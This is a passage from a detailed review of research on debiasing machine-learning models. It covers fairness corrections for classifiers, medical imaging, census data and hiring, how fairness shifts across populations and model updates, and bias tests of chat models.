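|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Labels with random errors | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| The model's outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

In the balanced versions, each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women. The labels then revealed almost nothing about gender, but the amplification was as large as before. Wang and colleagues attributed this to unlabelled features. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are cooking, but children often appear in cooking scenes. A model may learn to associate children with cooking, and since children appear more often with women across all the pictures, it will predict cooking too often for women. Balancing also cut the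 COCO images from 22,826 to 6,156, and the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, fell from 53.8 to 42.9.

The size of the amplification may be overstated because the gender classifier received graded scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset, and graded scores carry more information. This difference does not explain why balancing failed to reduce the amplification.

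Adversarial training worked much better, lowering the amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, while F1 fell by only 1.2 and 2.3 points. Blacking out the people in the COCO pictures removed less gender information than adversarial training and reduced accuracy more. Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to check the result, so they avoided the error of trusting the adversary used in training, which Elazar and Goldberg had exposed. Their measure shows how much the outputs reveal about gender, but not whether the model makes more mistakes about women.

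### Why fairness may not carry over to new data

Agrawal and colleagues compared three debiasing methods: reweighing, randomly flipping some predictions to achieve equalized odds, and their own method, which can target any group criterion. They applied each to a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The same correction on the same task could make the model fairer on one split of the data and less fair on another. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was usually about ten times the uncertainty in accuracy.

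Gaps between groups are harder to measure precisely than accuracy, partly because accuracy is an average over everyone, while a gap can be no more precise than the rate for the smaller group. Suppose a model assesses 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and its true approval rate is 50% in both groups. The standard error, or typical chance error, is 1.6 percentage points for the overall approval rate and 5.3 points for the gap between the groups. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of the gap would be 3.2 points.

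A model trained with a fairness penalty minimises a combination of the two quantities:

total = λ × prediction error + (1 − λ) × fairness gap

Agrawal and colleagues proved that the chance variation in this total includes, for each group, the term

(1 − λ)² × k² × σ² / π

Here π is the group's share of the population, σ² is the within-group variance of the quantity the criterion equalises, and k is how strongly the penalty reacts to a change in the group's rate. The term grows as fairness gets more weight and as the group gets smaller. A procedure that closes the gap completely in the training data therefore fits some chance differences that will not recur. In a simulation with 20,000 people, measured fairness became more variable as a group's share shrank, consistent with the formula.

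Prediction error also varies by chance, and its contribution to the variance of the total grows with λ², so the total usually varies least at a λ between 0 and 1. For example, if prediction error has a variance of 1, the fairness gap has a variance of 4, and the two are unrelated, the total has a variance of 4 at λ = 0, 0.8 at λ = 0.8, and 1 at λ = 1. This is the argument for partial debiasing, which applies a correction at less than full strength. In reweighing, a person whose full weight is 2 would receive 1.5 at half strength. A partial correction gave fairer results on unseen data than a full one in 12 of the 27 combinations of task and method.

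The theorem describes variation in the score of a fixed model, so it does not prove that a constrained model will be less fair on new data. The experiments are also limited, because Agrawal and colleagues left the models untuned and none of the nine tasks measured demographic parity, the goal of reweighing. Some apparent failures may therefore show only that correcting for one criterion did not improve another. This mismatch cannot explain every failure, because their own method targeted the criterion being measured and still failed, along with every other method, in four tasks.

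### How often corrections help

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested 17 methods, counting different settings of the same algorithm separately, on eight tasks drawn from five datasets. They applied the methods to seven kinds of model, repeated each experiment 50 times, and used four measures of fairness and 11 of predictive performance.

Debiasing significantly improved fairness in 46% of the scenarios (24% to 59%, depending on the fairness measure) and significantly reduced performance in 53%. Both fairness and performance worsened in 25%. No method gave the best trade-off between the two in every scenario, and the most successful one outperformed the others in only 30%.

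The 46% counts every method equally, including those that suit a task badly, and it includes fairness measures that a method did not target, some of which conflict. It is therefore not the chance that a well-chosen correction will work, and a developer who tries several methods on separate validation data should do better. But given the 25%, someone who applies a toolkit's method without checking it could easily do harm.

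### Separate cutoffs against more elaborate methods

Many of the methods compared are attempts to improve on the separate-cutoff method that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that earlier comparisons had put this method at a disadvantage in two ways. Researchers had used it to equalise error rates exactly while allowing other methods to leave a small gap, which reduces accuracy less. They had also compared methods applied to different models, so another method could perform better because its model's scores were better.

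To remove the second problem, Cruz and Hardt reversed each correction. They took the scores of a fairness-constrained model and chose the cutoffs that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness, to see how good the scores were. They then took the model with the most accurate scores and adjusted its cutoffs to allow error-rate gaps of various sizes.

"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" compares 1,000 models on each of five prediction tasks based on US census surveys, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people per task. The models came from 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, each with 50 different settings. In every task, the most accurate model, once its cutoffs were adjusted for each group, matched or beat the accuracy of all the others at every size of gap in error rates between groups. The result also held when the comparison included only Black and white people,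 and in a medical survey.

Hardt helped invent the method that performed best, but the code and results are public, and the finding agrees with a theorem from 2016. The theorem shows that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, using separate cutoffs for each group is close to the best way to achieve equalized odds. Still, in three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, though extra computing time may explain some of that advantage.

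Islam and colleagues found that when the training data contained errors, methods that adjust outputs were also more robust, while methods that changed the data or the training often missed their fairness targets.

Cruz and Hardt tested only equal error rates, and only on tabular data. On images or text, an ordinary model's scores may be further from the best possible. Their datasets were also far larger than those of Chen and colleagues, which ranged from 1,000 to about 45,000 records, so chance differences between groups mattered less. The study shows that separate cutoffs for each group are hard to improve on, but not that they will work well for a small organisation with a few hundred records.

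### When changing the cutoffs backfires

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested the separate-cutoff method from Fairlearn, a widely used toolkit, with cutoffs meant to achieve demographic parity. It ran eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, lending, health care and education. When the original gap in positive predictions was above 20 percentage points, the correction narrowed it in 9 of 14 cases. When the gap was below 5 points, the correction widened it in 3 of 4 cases. Two evaluations used the same law-school data, and counting only one of them changes the first result to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which is kept.

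The five failures among the large gaps disappeared after one of two checks. The first excluded groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. Narla measured the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single prediction could determine the result. The second check used records outside the model's training data to set the cutoffs. A random forest can almost memorise its training records, so cutoffs that equalise the groups in those records may not do so for new people.

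| Data and model | Gap as first measured (points) | Gap after the check (points) | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 | Group size |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | 20.2 → 16.3 | Group size |
| Census income, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | 30.1 → 11.4 | Group size |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 | Group size |
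| School performance, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7 | Unseen records |

Excluding small groups makes the measured gap more reliable, but the gap then doesn't show how the model treats people in those groups. Choosing cutoffs on unseen records produced smaller improvements than the original procedure for the other two kinds of model in the school and health data.

There is weaker evidence that corrections harm models that are already nearly fair. One of the three gaps grew only from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The other two came from farm loans, where the groups were types of business, and the larger of those two increases was from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Narla still draws a sensible conclusion, that a developer should measure the gap before trying to correct it.

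Narla also tested a monitor that adds up small excesses over a 10-point limit and eventually raises an alarm. It flagged nine corrected models soon after deployment because they had never met the limit, and five others within eight steps of a shift in their results. Narla simulated both the deployment and the shift, setting the shift to reverse 60% of each model's correction. The test shows that the monitor can detect such a change, but not how often or how quickly real systems drift.

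### Levelling down

A gap between groups can close in ways that affect people very differently. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and a model detects 90 cases in group A and 70 in group B.

| | Found in A | Found in B | Gap | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 70 | 20 | 160 |
| Levelling down | 70 | 70 | 0 | 140 |
| Trading cases | 80 | 80 | 0 | 160 |
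| Better prediction for B | 90 | 90 | 0 | 180 |

Equal opportunity holds in the last three rows, so a developer who measures only the gap cannot tell them apart. In the second row, the correction harms 20 people in group A and helps nobody. The correction that Zhang and colleagues applied to an income model came close to this result.

Levelling down is a particular risk under equalized odds. Changing a cutoff adds no information about anyone, and strict equality requires a pair of error rates that the model can achieve in every group. Cruz and Hardt explain that this can force a developer to randomize some decisions for the better-predicted groups. In their example, allowing a 5-point gap made randomization unnecessary. Chen and colleagues used an extreme form of levelling down as a baseline, replacing more and more predictions with the most common answer. A model that gives everyone the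 same answer is useless, but it satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds.

Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, applied nine corrections, alone and in 50 combinations, to logistic regression on four datasets and measured the effects on each group. On the census income data, 13 of these single or combined corrections narrowed the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed. Only three of the 13 lowered that share for both sexes. Five lowered it for women but raised it for men, and the other five did not lower it for women.

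Results across all four datasets were more mixed. The disadvantaged groups received a positive prediction 34% of the time with no correction and 44% with three corrections. However, their average F1 score fell from 63% to 49%, while the advantaged groups' score fell from 69% to 61%. Ghai and colleagues point out that this loss may matter less than more equal outcomes, because it is measured against records of past discrimination. Their experiments used default settings and only three random splits, so the exact counts could change with better tuning.

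Narla's lending data show that a ratio between groups can hide a large change in every group. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought this ratio to almost exactly 1, but it also raised predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in every income group. Only 20% of borrowers had defaulted. A lender that rejected everyone the model flagged would turn away far more poor borrowers than before. The fairness rule may not fully explain the increase, because the correction also changed the measure of accuracy that the cutoffs were chosen to maximise, and Narla did not test that change separately.

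### What benchmarks leave out

Most of these comparisons use the same few datasets, some of which are flawed. Cruz and Hardt excluded COMPAS because of problems with how its data were gathered. They also rejected the German credit data, which have only 1,000 records from 1973–1975 and cannot be used to determine each person's sex accurately. Schelter and colleagues had used the German data, with sex as the protected attribute, to argue that tuning reduces instability.

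Removing incomplete records can also hide a disparity. In the census income data, country of origin is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people. Friedler and colleagues dropped incomplete records, so their results do not show how the methods treat people with missing information.

A random split tests a model on new people from the same population, with labels from the same source, so it cannot reveal errors in those labels or how a correction would perform in another place or a later year. Many benchmark tasks also involve no real decision. Classifying a person's 1994 income as above $50,000 affects nobody, so the results do not show how a mistake would harm that person or whether staff would follow the prediction.

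Most of the comparisons test methods that correct for one protected attribute at a time. A model can have equal error rates for men and women overall, and for each ethnic group overall, while doing badly for women in one ethnic group. Friedler and colleagues tried correcting for race and sex together on the census data, and the results of one of the four methods varied much more than when it corrected for either alone. Combining attributes divides people into smaller groups, whose rates are harder to estimate.

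## Tests with corrected labels and with new populations

Some researchers have tested debiasing more strictly than a random split of a benchmark dataset allows. One approach is to replace labels that record discrimination with estimates of what a fair decision would have been. Another is to train and debias a model on data from one place or year and test it on data from another.

### Measuring discrimination with fictitious applicants

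In an audit study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are equally good on average but differ in a protected attribute. Because the researchers assign the attribute at random, any difference in responses beyond chance comes from how employers treat that attribute. Researchers cannot isolate this effect using ordinary hiring records, because real applicants from different groups may also differ in other ways.

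In a field experiment on age published in 2019, Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 résumés for applicants aged about 30, 50 or 65 to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The jobs were in sales, administrative assistance, janitorial work and security. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used the results to test automated hiring in *The Illusion of Fairness*. They combined the two older groups into one. Employers had called these older applicants back 14% of the time, compared with 19% for younger applicants.

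They trained models to predict callbacks from age and features such as typing speed, volunteer work and knowledge of Spanish, as a firm might do to automate its past decisions. To correct the training data, they deleted rejected older applicants at random until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each model then selected the top 16% of applicants, which matched the employers' overall callback rate.

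The fairness measure was the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones. A false positive is an applicant labeled "no callback" whom the model selects, so correcting the labels can change the gap even if the model's decisions stay the same. Sariola and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary model that had wrongly selected 30 of 100 rejected younger applicants and 20 of 100 rejected older ones. They then supposed that 20 other younger applicants had received callbacks only because of their age, and that the model had selected 15 of them. They also supposed that 20 of the rejected older applicants had deserved a callback, and that the model had selected 15 of those 20.

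| | Labelled "no callback" | Selected by the model | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, recorded labels | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Older, recorded labels | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Younger, corrected labels | 120 | 45 | 37.5% |
| Older, corrected labels | 80 | 5 | 6.25% |

The gap grows from 10 to 31 percentage points. Much of the increase depends on the assumption that the model selected 15 of the 20 wrongly rejected older applicants. If it had selected only four, the older group's rate would have stayed at 20% and the gap would have been 17.5 points.

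### What the corrected labels revealed

An audit study can show how much discrimination a group faced, but not which applicants lost a callback because of it. To decide which labels to change, Sariola and colleagues trained a random forest to estimate each applicant's chance of a callback at their actual age and in the other age group, with everything else unchanged. The difference is the estimated effect of age. Their procedure removes the callback of the younger applicant whose age helped most, gives a callback to a rejected older applicant, and repeats this until the callback rates are equal. (As printed, it chooses the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect. This may be a misprint, since the stated aim is to change the decisions that age influenced most.)

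Equal callback rates are a reasonable target here because the experimenters designed the résumés to be comparable. In ordinary records, one group may be better qualified, so nobody would know how many labels to change.

The table shows the random forest's results. A positive gap favours younger applicants.

| Training data | Test labels | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Recorded | 3.8 |
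| Equal callback rates | Recorded | −3.1 |
| Equal callback rates | Corrected | 4.2 |
| Corrected labels | Corrected | 1.7 |

Equalising the callback rates slightly overcorrected the model when measured against the recorded labels, but the model still favoured younger applicants when measured against the corrected ones. The gap was larger with a neural network, at 9.5 points, the disparity of about 10% that Sariola and colleagues emphasise. Deleting rejected older applicants evens out the totals, but many good older applicants remain in the training data as examples of people to reject.

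Training on corrected labels reduced the random forest's gap from 4.2 to 1.7 points and lowered its AUC by about one point. The evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem, because the same procedure had corrected the test labels. Sariola and colleagues also did not test an uncorrected model on the corrected labels, so equalising the callback rates may have contributed to the reduction.

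The exact size of the effect is uncertain too. According to the published counts, equalizing the callback rates takes about 408 label changes in each age group. If the model's selections stayed the same, those changes could move the gap by at most about 5 points, but the reported change is 7.3 points.

Hidden discrimination grew when the employers' decisions were more biased. Sariola and colleagues removed older applicants with callbacks until the difference in callback rates reached 10 points. After they equalised the rates in the training data, the random forest had a gap of −3.8 points on recorded labels and 13.3 points on corrected labels. Their own remedy left a gap of 4.9 points.

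They also imitated an ordinary applicant pool, in which age may be linked to a useful skill. Because employers preferred Spanish speakers, the researchers resampled the data until 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones listed Spanish. The neural network with equalised callback rates appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on recorded labels, but it favoured younger ones by 27 points on corrected labels.

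The study covers one protected attribute and one field experiment. It compares the remedy with only one standard correction and not with equal opportunity, which can in theory overcome some kinds of label bias. The applicants were fictitious, so nobody can check which of them would have done the job well.

### Moving a model between states and years

Many fairness results come from the 1994 US census data that Zhang and colleagues, Kamiran and Calders, and others used to predict who earned over $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found more than 300 fairness papers that used these data. Only about 24% of people earned over $50,000 in 1994, and the rates were lower for Black people (12%) and women (11%). When Ding and colleagues varied this cutoff, the gaps between groups changed, and enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more near $25,000 than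 near $50,000.

"Retiring Adult" (2021) introduced datasets built from census surveys covering every US state from 2014 to 2018. The paper trained an income model in one state, set separate cutoffs so that Black and white people there received positive predictions at equal rates, and then tested the model in the other states. A model that achieved parity in its own state could lose it in another, and the size of the gap was hard to predict.

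Corrections held up much better over time. Ding and colleagues applied three types of correction to models trained on national data from 2014. By 2018 the models had become slightly less accurate, but their demographic parity gaps had hardly changed, so a model that met the criterion in 2014 still met it. This is one of the clearest successes in this literature, although the test covered only four years and only predictions of income.

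A developer also has to choose whether to apply a correction nationally or state by state. With one set of cutoffs for the whole country, the model was 79.2% accurate and the national gap between white and Black people was 0.3 points. With a separate model and correction for each state, accuracy was 80.2% and the gap was −0.6 points. Both approaches nearly closed the national gap, but gaps in different states can cancel out in a national figure.

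Training on more and newer data did not remove the racial disparity. In the 1994 data, an uncorrected model correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners. A model trained on 1.6 million records from 2018 identified 66.5% and 51.7%, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. The two tasks are not quite the same, because $50,000, the cutoff for a high earner, was worth less in 2018.

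### When fairness can transfer

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out conditions under which a fairness gap stays the same in a new population. For demographic parity, each group must have the same mix of features as before. For equalized odds, the mix must be the same as before among members of each group who have the same outcome.

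Suppose a model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in each of two groups, and 20% of each group is ill. It flags 24% of both groups, so it satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity. At another hospital, 40% of one group is ill, but ill and healthy patients have the same distribution of features as at the first. The model still satisfies equalized odds there, but it violates demographic parity because it flags 38% of that group and 24% of the other.

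These conditions may explain why parity lasted in the census data while accuracy fell. Demographic parity depends on people's features, not their outcomes. If wages rose but people's ages, schooling and jobs stayed much the same, more people would earn over $50,000 but the model's predictions would not change.

Schrouff and colleagues examined two medical models for which the conditions did not hold. The first identified skin conditions from photographs and was trained on cases from two US states. The researchers counted the model as correct if its top three predictions included the right condition. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points on US patients and 12.86 on patients from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older and had a different mix of skin conditions, and the photographs differed too. The model appeared fair in the US without any debiasing.

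The second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units at the same Boston hospital. Before correction, the accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both kinds of unit. They adjusted the predictions to achieve equalized odds by age in the general units. The gap fell to 0.8 points in those units but rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units.

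The correction may have backfired because the original model did worse for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other age groups in the general units, but better in the cardiac units. An adjustment that helped this group in the general units could therefore have added to its advantage in the cardiac units.

Schrouff and colleagues developed statistical tests to identify what differs between two populations. The tests require data from the new population and an assumed diagram of what causes what. They can show why a correction failed but may not point to a better one. In the intensive-care example, keeping only the features that met the conditions for transfer would have left the model with no inputs.

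### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, training 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They used six training algorithms, including ordinary training, reweighting by group and adversarial debiasing. The models' tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, or to identify images that showed no disease. The researchers considered a model fair if it missed illness equally often in each group.

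On the Boston data, the rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Some debiased models closed this gap while ranking patients about as well overall. However, when the task was to recognise images without disease, models with smaller gaps in missed illness had lower precision and larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched reality.

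Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They compared the models' fairness in Boston with their fairness elsewhere for 16 pairings of a diagnostic task and a protected attribute. In five pairings, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The relationship was positive but weak in three others and stronger in the remaining eight. The correlation was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs when fairness was measured by age, and −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung when it was measured by sex and race combined.

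Moving a model to a new population can create a gap between groups by raising one group's error rate more than another's. In one example, an ordinary model trained on Californian X-rays wrongly classed sick men and women as healthy about equally often in California. In Boston, the error rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for men and 3.9 higher for women, which created a gap of 3.2 points. Equalising the rates in California alone would not have prevented this.

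The models that transferred best contained the least demographic information. Yang and colleagues measured this by training a new classifier to predict age, sex or race from each model's internal vectors. They then compared ways to choose a model using only the original hospital's data. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model with the least information about the attribute led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training algorithms, DANN, a form of adversarial debiasing, had the smallest average gap.

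The X-ray results favour stronger removal methods. They also suggest that partial removal can help when a model is used at a new hospital, even though Elazar and Goldberg found that adversarial training leaves some demographic information behind. The benefit is an average across hospitals, so it does not guarantee fairness at any one of them. The evidence on race is narrower, because only the Boston and Californian datasets recorded it. Yang and colleagues also judged the models against each hospital's own labels, so the test could not detect label bias that all the hospitals shared.

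### Guarantees for unknown populations

Newer methods are meant to guarantee fairness before anyone has data from the new population. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, calculate the worst fairness gap a model could have in any population within a chosen distance of the observed sample. Distance here means how much one population's data would have to change to match the other's. An auditor can use the result to certify a model for every population within the chosen distance, but the certificate is only useful if that distance is large enough to include the population the model will be used on.

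*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines a fair classifier as one whose behaviour stays stable under socially relevant changes in the data, such as a change in the mix of protected groups. Its guarantees cover every mix of groups, so the developer does not need to know the new mix in advance. The guarantees would help a lender whose applicant pool gets older while applicants within each age group stay similar. They alone would not protect the skin model, because the diseases and photographs changed as well as the patients' ages.

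### Auditing models that keep changing

Models in use also change when their owners update them. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed models that predicted death, readmission to hospital or pneumonia after surgery, in a study covering 1.7 million operations. They trained the models on patients treated at US veterans' hospitals in 2013, then tested them every quarter until 2023. They kept one version of each model fixed and updated another whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from actual outcomes in the whole population.

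The models' fairness changed over the decade, and updating them had mixed effects. The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and white patients, but it lost more for Black patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened. The accuracy gap between men and women grew in all three original models. Updating brought it back to about its original size for readmission, limited its growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia.

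The pneumonia model's gap between men and women narrowed because its predicted risks became less reliable for men but not for women. Updating the model repaired the predictions for men, so the gap was larger than it would have been without the update. None of the models in the study had a fairness correction, so the study shows how fairness can drift during ordinary use, but not how long a correction lasts.

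Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, studied how an owner could update a model without invalidating an earlier audit. The auditor receives a sample of the model's decisions and the set of models the owner might switch to, then looks for replacements with the same demographic parity gap. Ajarra and Basu proved that this is possible for any finite set of models, but not for every infinite one. Their guarantee applies to the population the sample came from. A replacement with the same parity gap may still have different error rates.

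An owner could instead measure fairness repeatedly. Narla notes that Amazon sells a service that recalculates bias measures on live data and sends an alert when they leave an allowed range. But Ceross and Zhu (2026) showed in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* that gaps estimated from small samples can mislead an auditor about whether an update helped.

Suppose the original model has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, and an update raises it to 55% in one of them, so the gap grows by 5 points. An auditor tests both models on 500 cases that are actually positive from the group that improved and 2,000 from the other. The original model will almost always show some gap by chance, and these chance gaps don't cancel out on average because the auditor ignores which group is ahead. On average, the auditor will overstate the original gap by about 2 points and so estimate that the update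 widened it by only 3. Averaging ten such audits would make the estimate steadier but would not remove this error.

Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits, each with 12,500 cases divided equally among ten periods. The auditor had to decide whether updating had reduced the gap, increased it or changed it by less than half a point. Two methods of calculating the uncertainty were applied to the same data, and most audits were inconclusive with either one. The first, a standard method, gave 78 correct answers and 3 wrong ones. The second gave 376 correct answers and 43 wrong ones, including 13 false findings of a reduction.

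Ceross and Zhu recommend that auditors choose how large a change must be to count as meaningful. They also recommend reporting each group's error rates as well as the gap between them, because an update can close the gap by increasing errors for the group that had fewer.

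## Tests of language models trained or prompted to avoid bias

A chat model such as ChatGPT can show bias in more ways than a classifier that outputs a risk score. It may reject a stereotype when a user asks about it directly, yet follow it when recommending people for jobs. Researchers therefore test whether debiasing has changed a model's decisions or only its answers to direct questions about stereotypes.

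### How developers debias chat models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, mostly from the web, and they can filter out hateful pages beforehand. Next they train it on sample answers. People or another model also compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Anyone who uses the finished model can add an instruction to the prompt, such as one to disregard race and sex. People with access to the model's internals can also edit its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

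Training on answers and preferences seems to weaken some biases. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had only learned to predict text favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did.

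### Bias that appears through dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, argued that training language models to avoid bias removes overt bias but leaves covert bias. Overt bias appears when a prompt names a group, and covert bias when a prompt only hints at one. The researchers gave 12 models texts in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like. The newest model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Some texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one that began "I be so happy" and another that began "I am so happy".

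The adjectives GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 linked most strongly to African Americans were all positive when a prompt named the group, such as "brilliant", but those linked to writers of African American English were all negative, such as "lazy". Across the models, the adjectives for dialect writers most closely matched the stereotypes Americans reported in a 1933 survey. The models also assigned these writers less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

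To study preference training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, a predecessor trained without human feedback. They rated adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Average rating of the adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The small improvement in the second row could be due to chance. The gap between overt and covert bias therefore widened because overt bias decreased, and there is no good evidence here that human feedback made covert bias worse. The comparison also involves only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways. Larger models did show more covert prejudice than smaller ones, although they processed the dialect better.

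Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the failure occurs because common datasets for preference training contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. If they are right, adding such examples might correct it. Their results cannot show how models released since 2023 treat dialect.

### Do association tests predict decisions?

Psychologists measure implicit bias by timing how quickly people pair words for social groups with other words. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted this test for chat models, and the journal *PNAS* published a version of the work in 2025. They gave a model two names or group labels and a list of words, and told it to write one of the two labels after each word. For a test of girls, boys and school subjects, the score is

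bias = (share of the girls' words that are humanities) + (share of the boys' words that are sciences) − 1

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, and 0 means it showed no tendency. In one typical answer, GPT-4 assigned five humanities and two sciences to "girl", and two humanities and five sciences to "boy", which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

Bai and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. On average the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, even though GPT-4 had shown almost none on standard benchmarks. The strongest racial associations linked the word "black" with negative words, weapons and guilt. The association was weaker, but still present, with African names, so some of it may reflect ordinary uses of the colour word.

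In a second set of tests, the models had to make decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended which should apply for an executive post and which for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive post. Across the eight models, decisions again disadvantaged the marginalised group on 19 of 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker than in the associations.

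Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete both tasks in a single prompt to test whether one kind of bias predicts the other. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalised group by 2.68. With a one-point rise, a model that would otherwise decide against that group half the time would do so about 73% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it appears because GPT-4's word pairs were still in its context when it made the decision and may have influenced it. The researchers had also written the decision tasks to match the associations. Katô and Miyao's experiments with word embeddings showed that such matching can raise a correlation considerably.

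GPT-4 was less biased when it assessed one person and answered yes or no than when it had to divide two roles between two people. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants may therefore get more biased results than one who has it judge each application alone. Bai and colleagues say it is debated how well implicit bias predicts behavior, in people as well as models, and they recommend their score as a first indicator of where to look. The score alone cannot establish whether a hiring system discriminates.

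Results for these models may not apply to newer ones. Bai and colleagues found similar associations in GPT-4o, but *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026), which also adapts a psychological test, reports that models differ in whether they show biased associations.

### Prompts that make a model evasive

The simplest way to correct bias is to add an instruction to the prompt. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, found that such an instruction can lower a model's bias score by making it avoid the question. They used BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social groups. A question might describe a grandfather and his grandson using a phone app and ask who struggled with it. The correct answer is "unknown" in the ambiguous version, where the text doesn't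 reveal who struggled, while the clear version includes that information.

On three older models, the researchers tried three kinds of prompt: a request to reconsider the first answer, a short added phrase, and an instruction to reason step by step about bias. The table shows the most successful prompt for each model on ambiguous questions.

| Model and prompt | Ambiguous questions correct | Clear questions correct | Clear questions answered "unknown" | Bias score on clear questions |
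|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 35.9% | 77.3% | 13.4% | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B, added phrase | 90.0% | 17.1% | 77.1% | 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5, original | 78.6% | 89.1% | 7.1% | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 98.0% | 71.5% | 26.8% | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 44.9% | 44.0% | 31.2% | 2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, step by step | 62.0% | 32.7% | 43.3% | 1.6 |

All three models improved on ambiguous questions and got worse on clear ones. The bias score fails to register the damage because it leaves out "unknown" answers:

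bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers except "unknown") − 1

Suppose a model follows the stereotype in 55 of 100 clear questions and contradicts it in 45. Its bias score is 10%. If a new prompt makes it answer "unknown" 90 times and split the other ten evenly, the score falls to a perfect 0, although at least 90 answers are now wrong. The score can also worsen when accuracy improves. When Llama 2 reconsidered its answers, it got 55.1% of the clear questions right instead of 44.0%, but its bias score rose from 2.4 to 4.4. The same model had labelled more than 90% of unbiased answers as biased, which suggests that it reacted more to the mention of a group than to what the text said about it.

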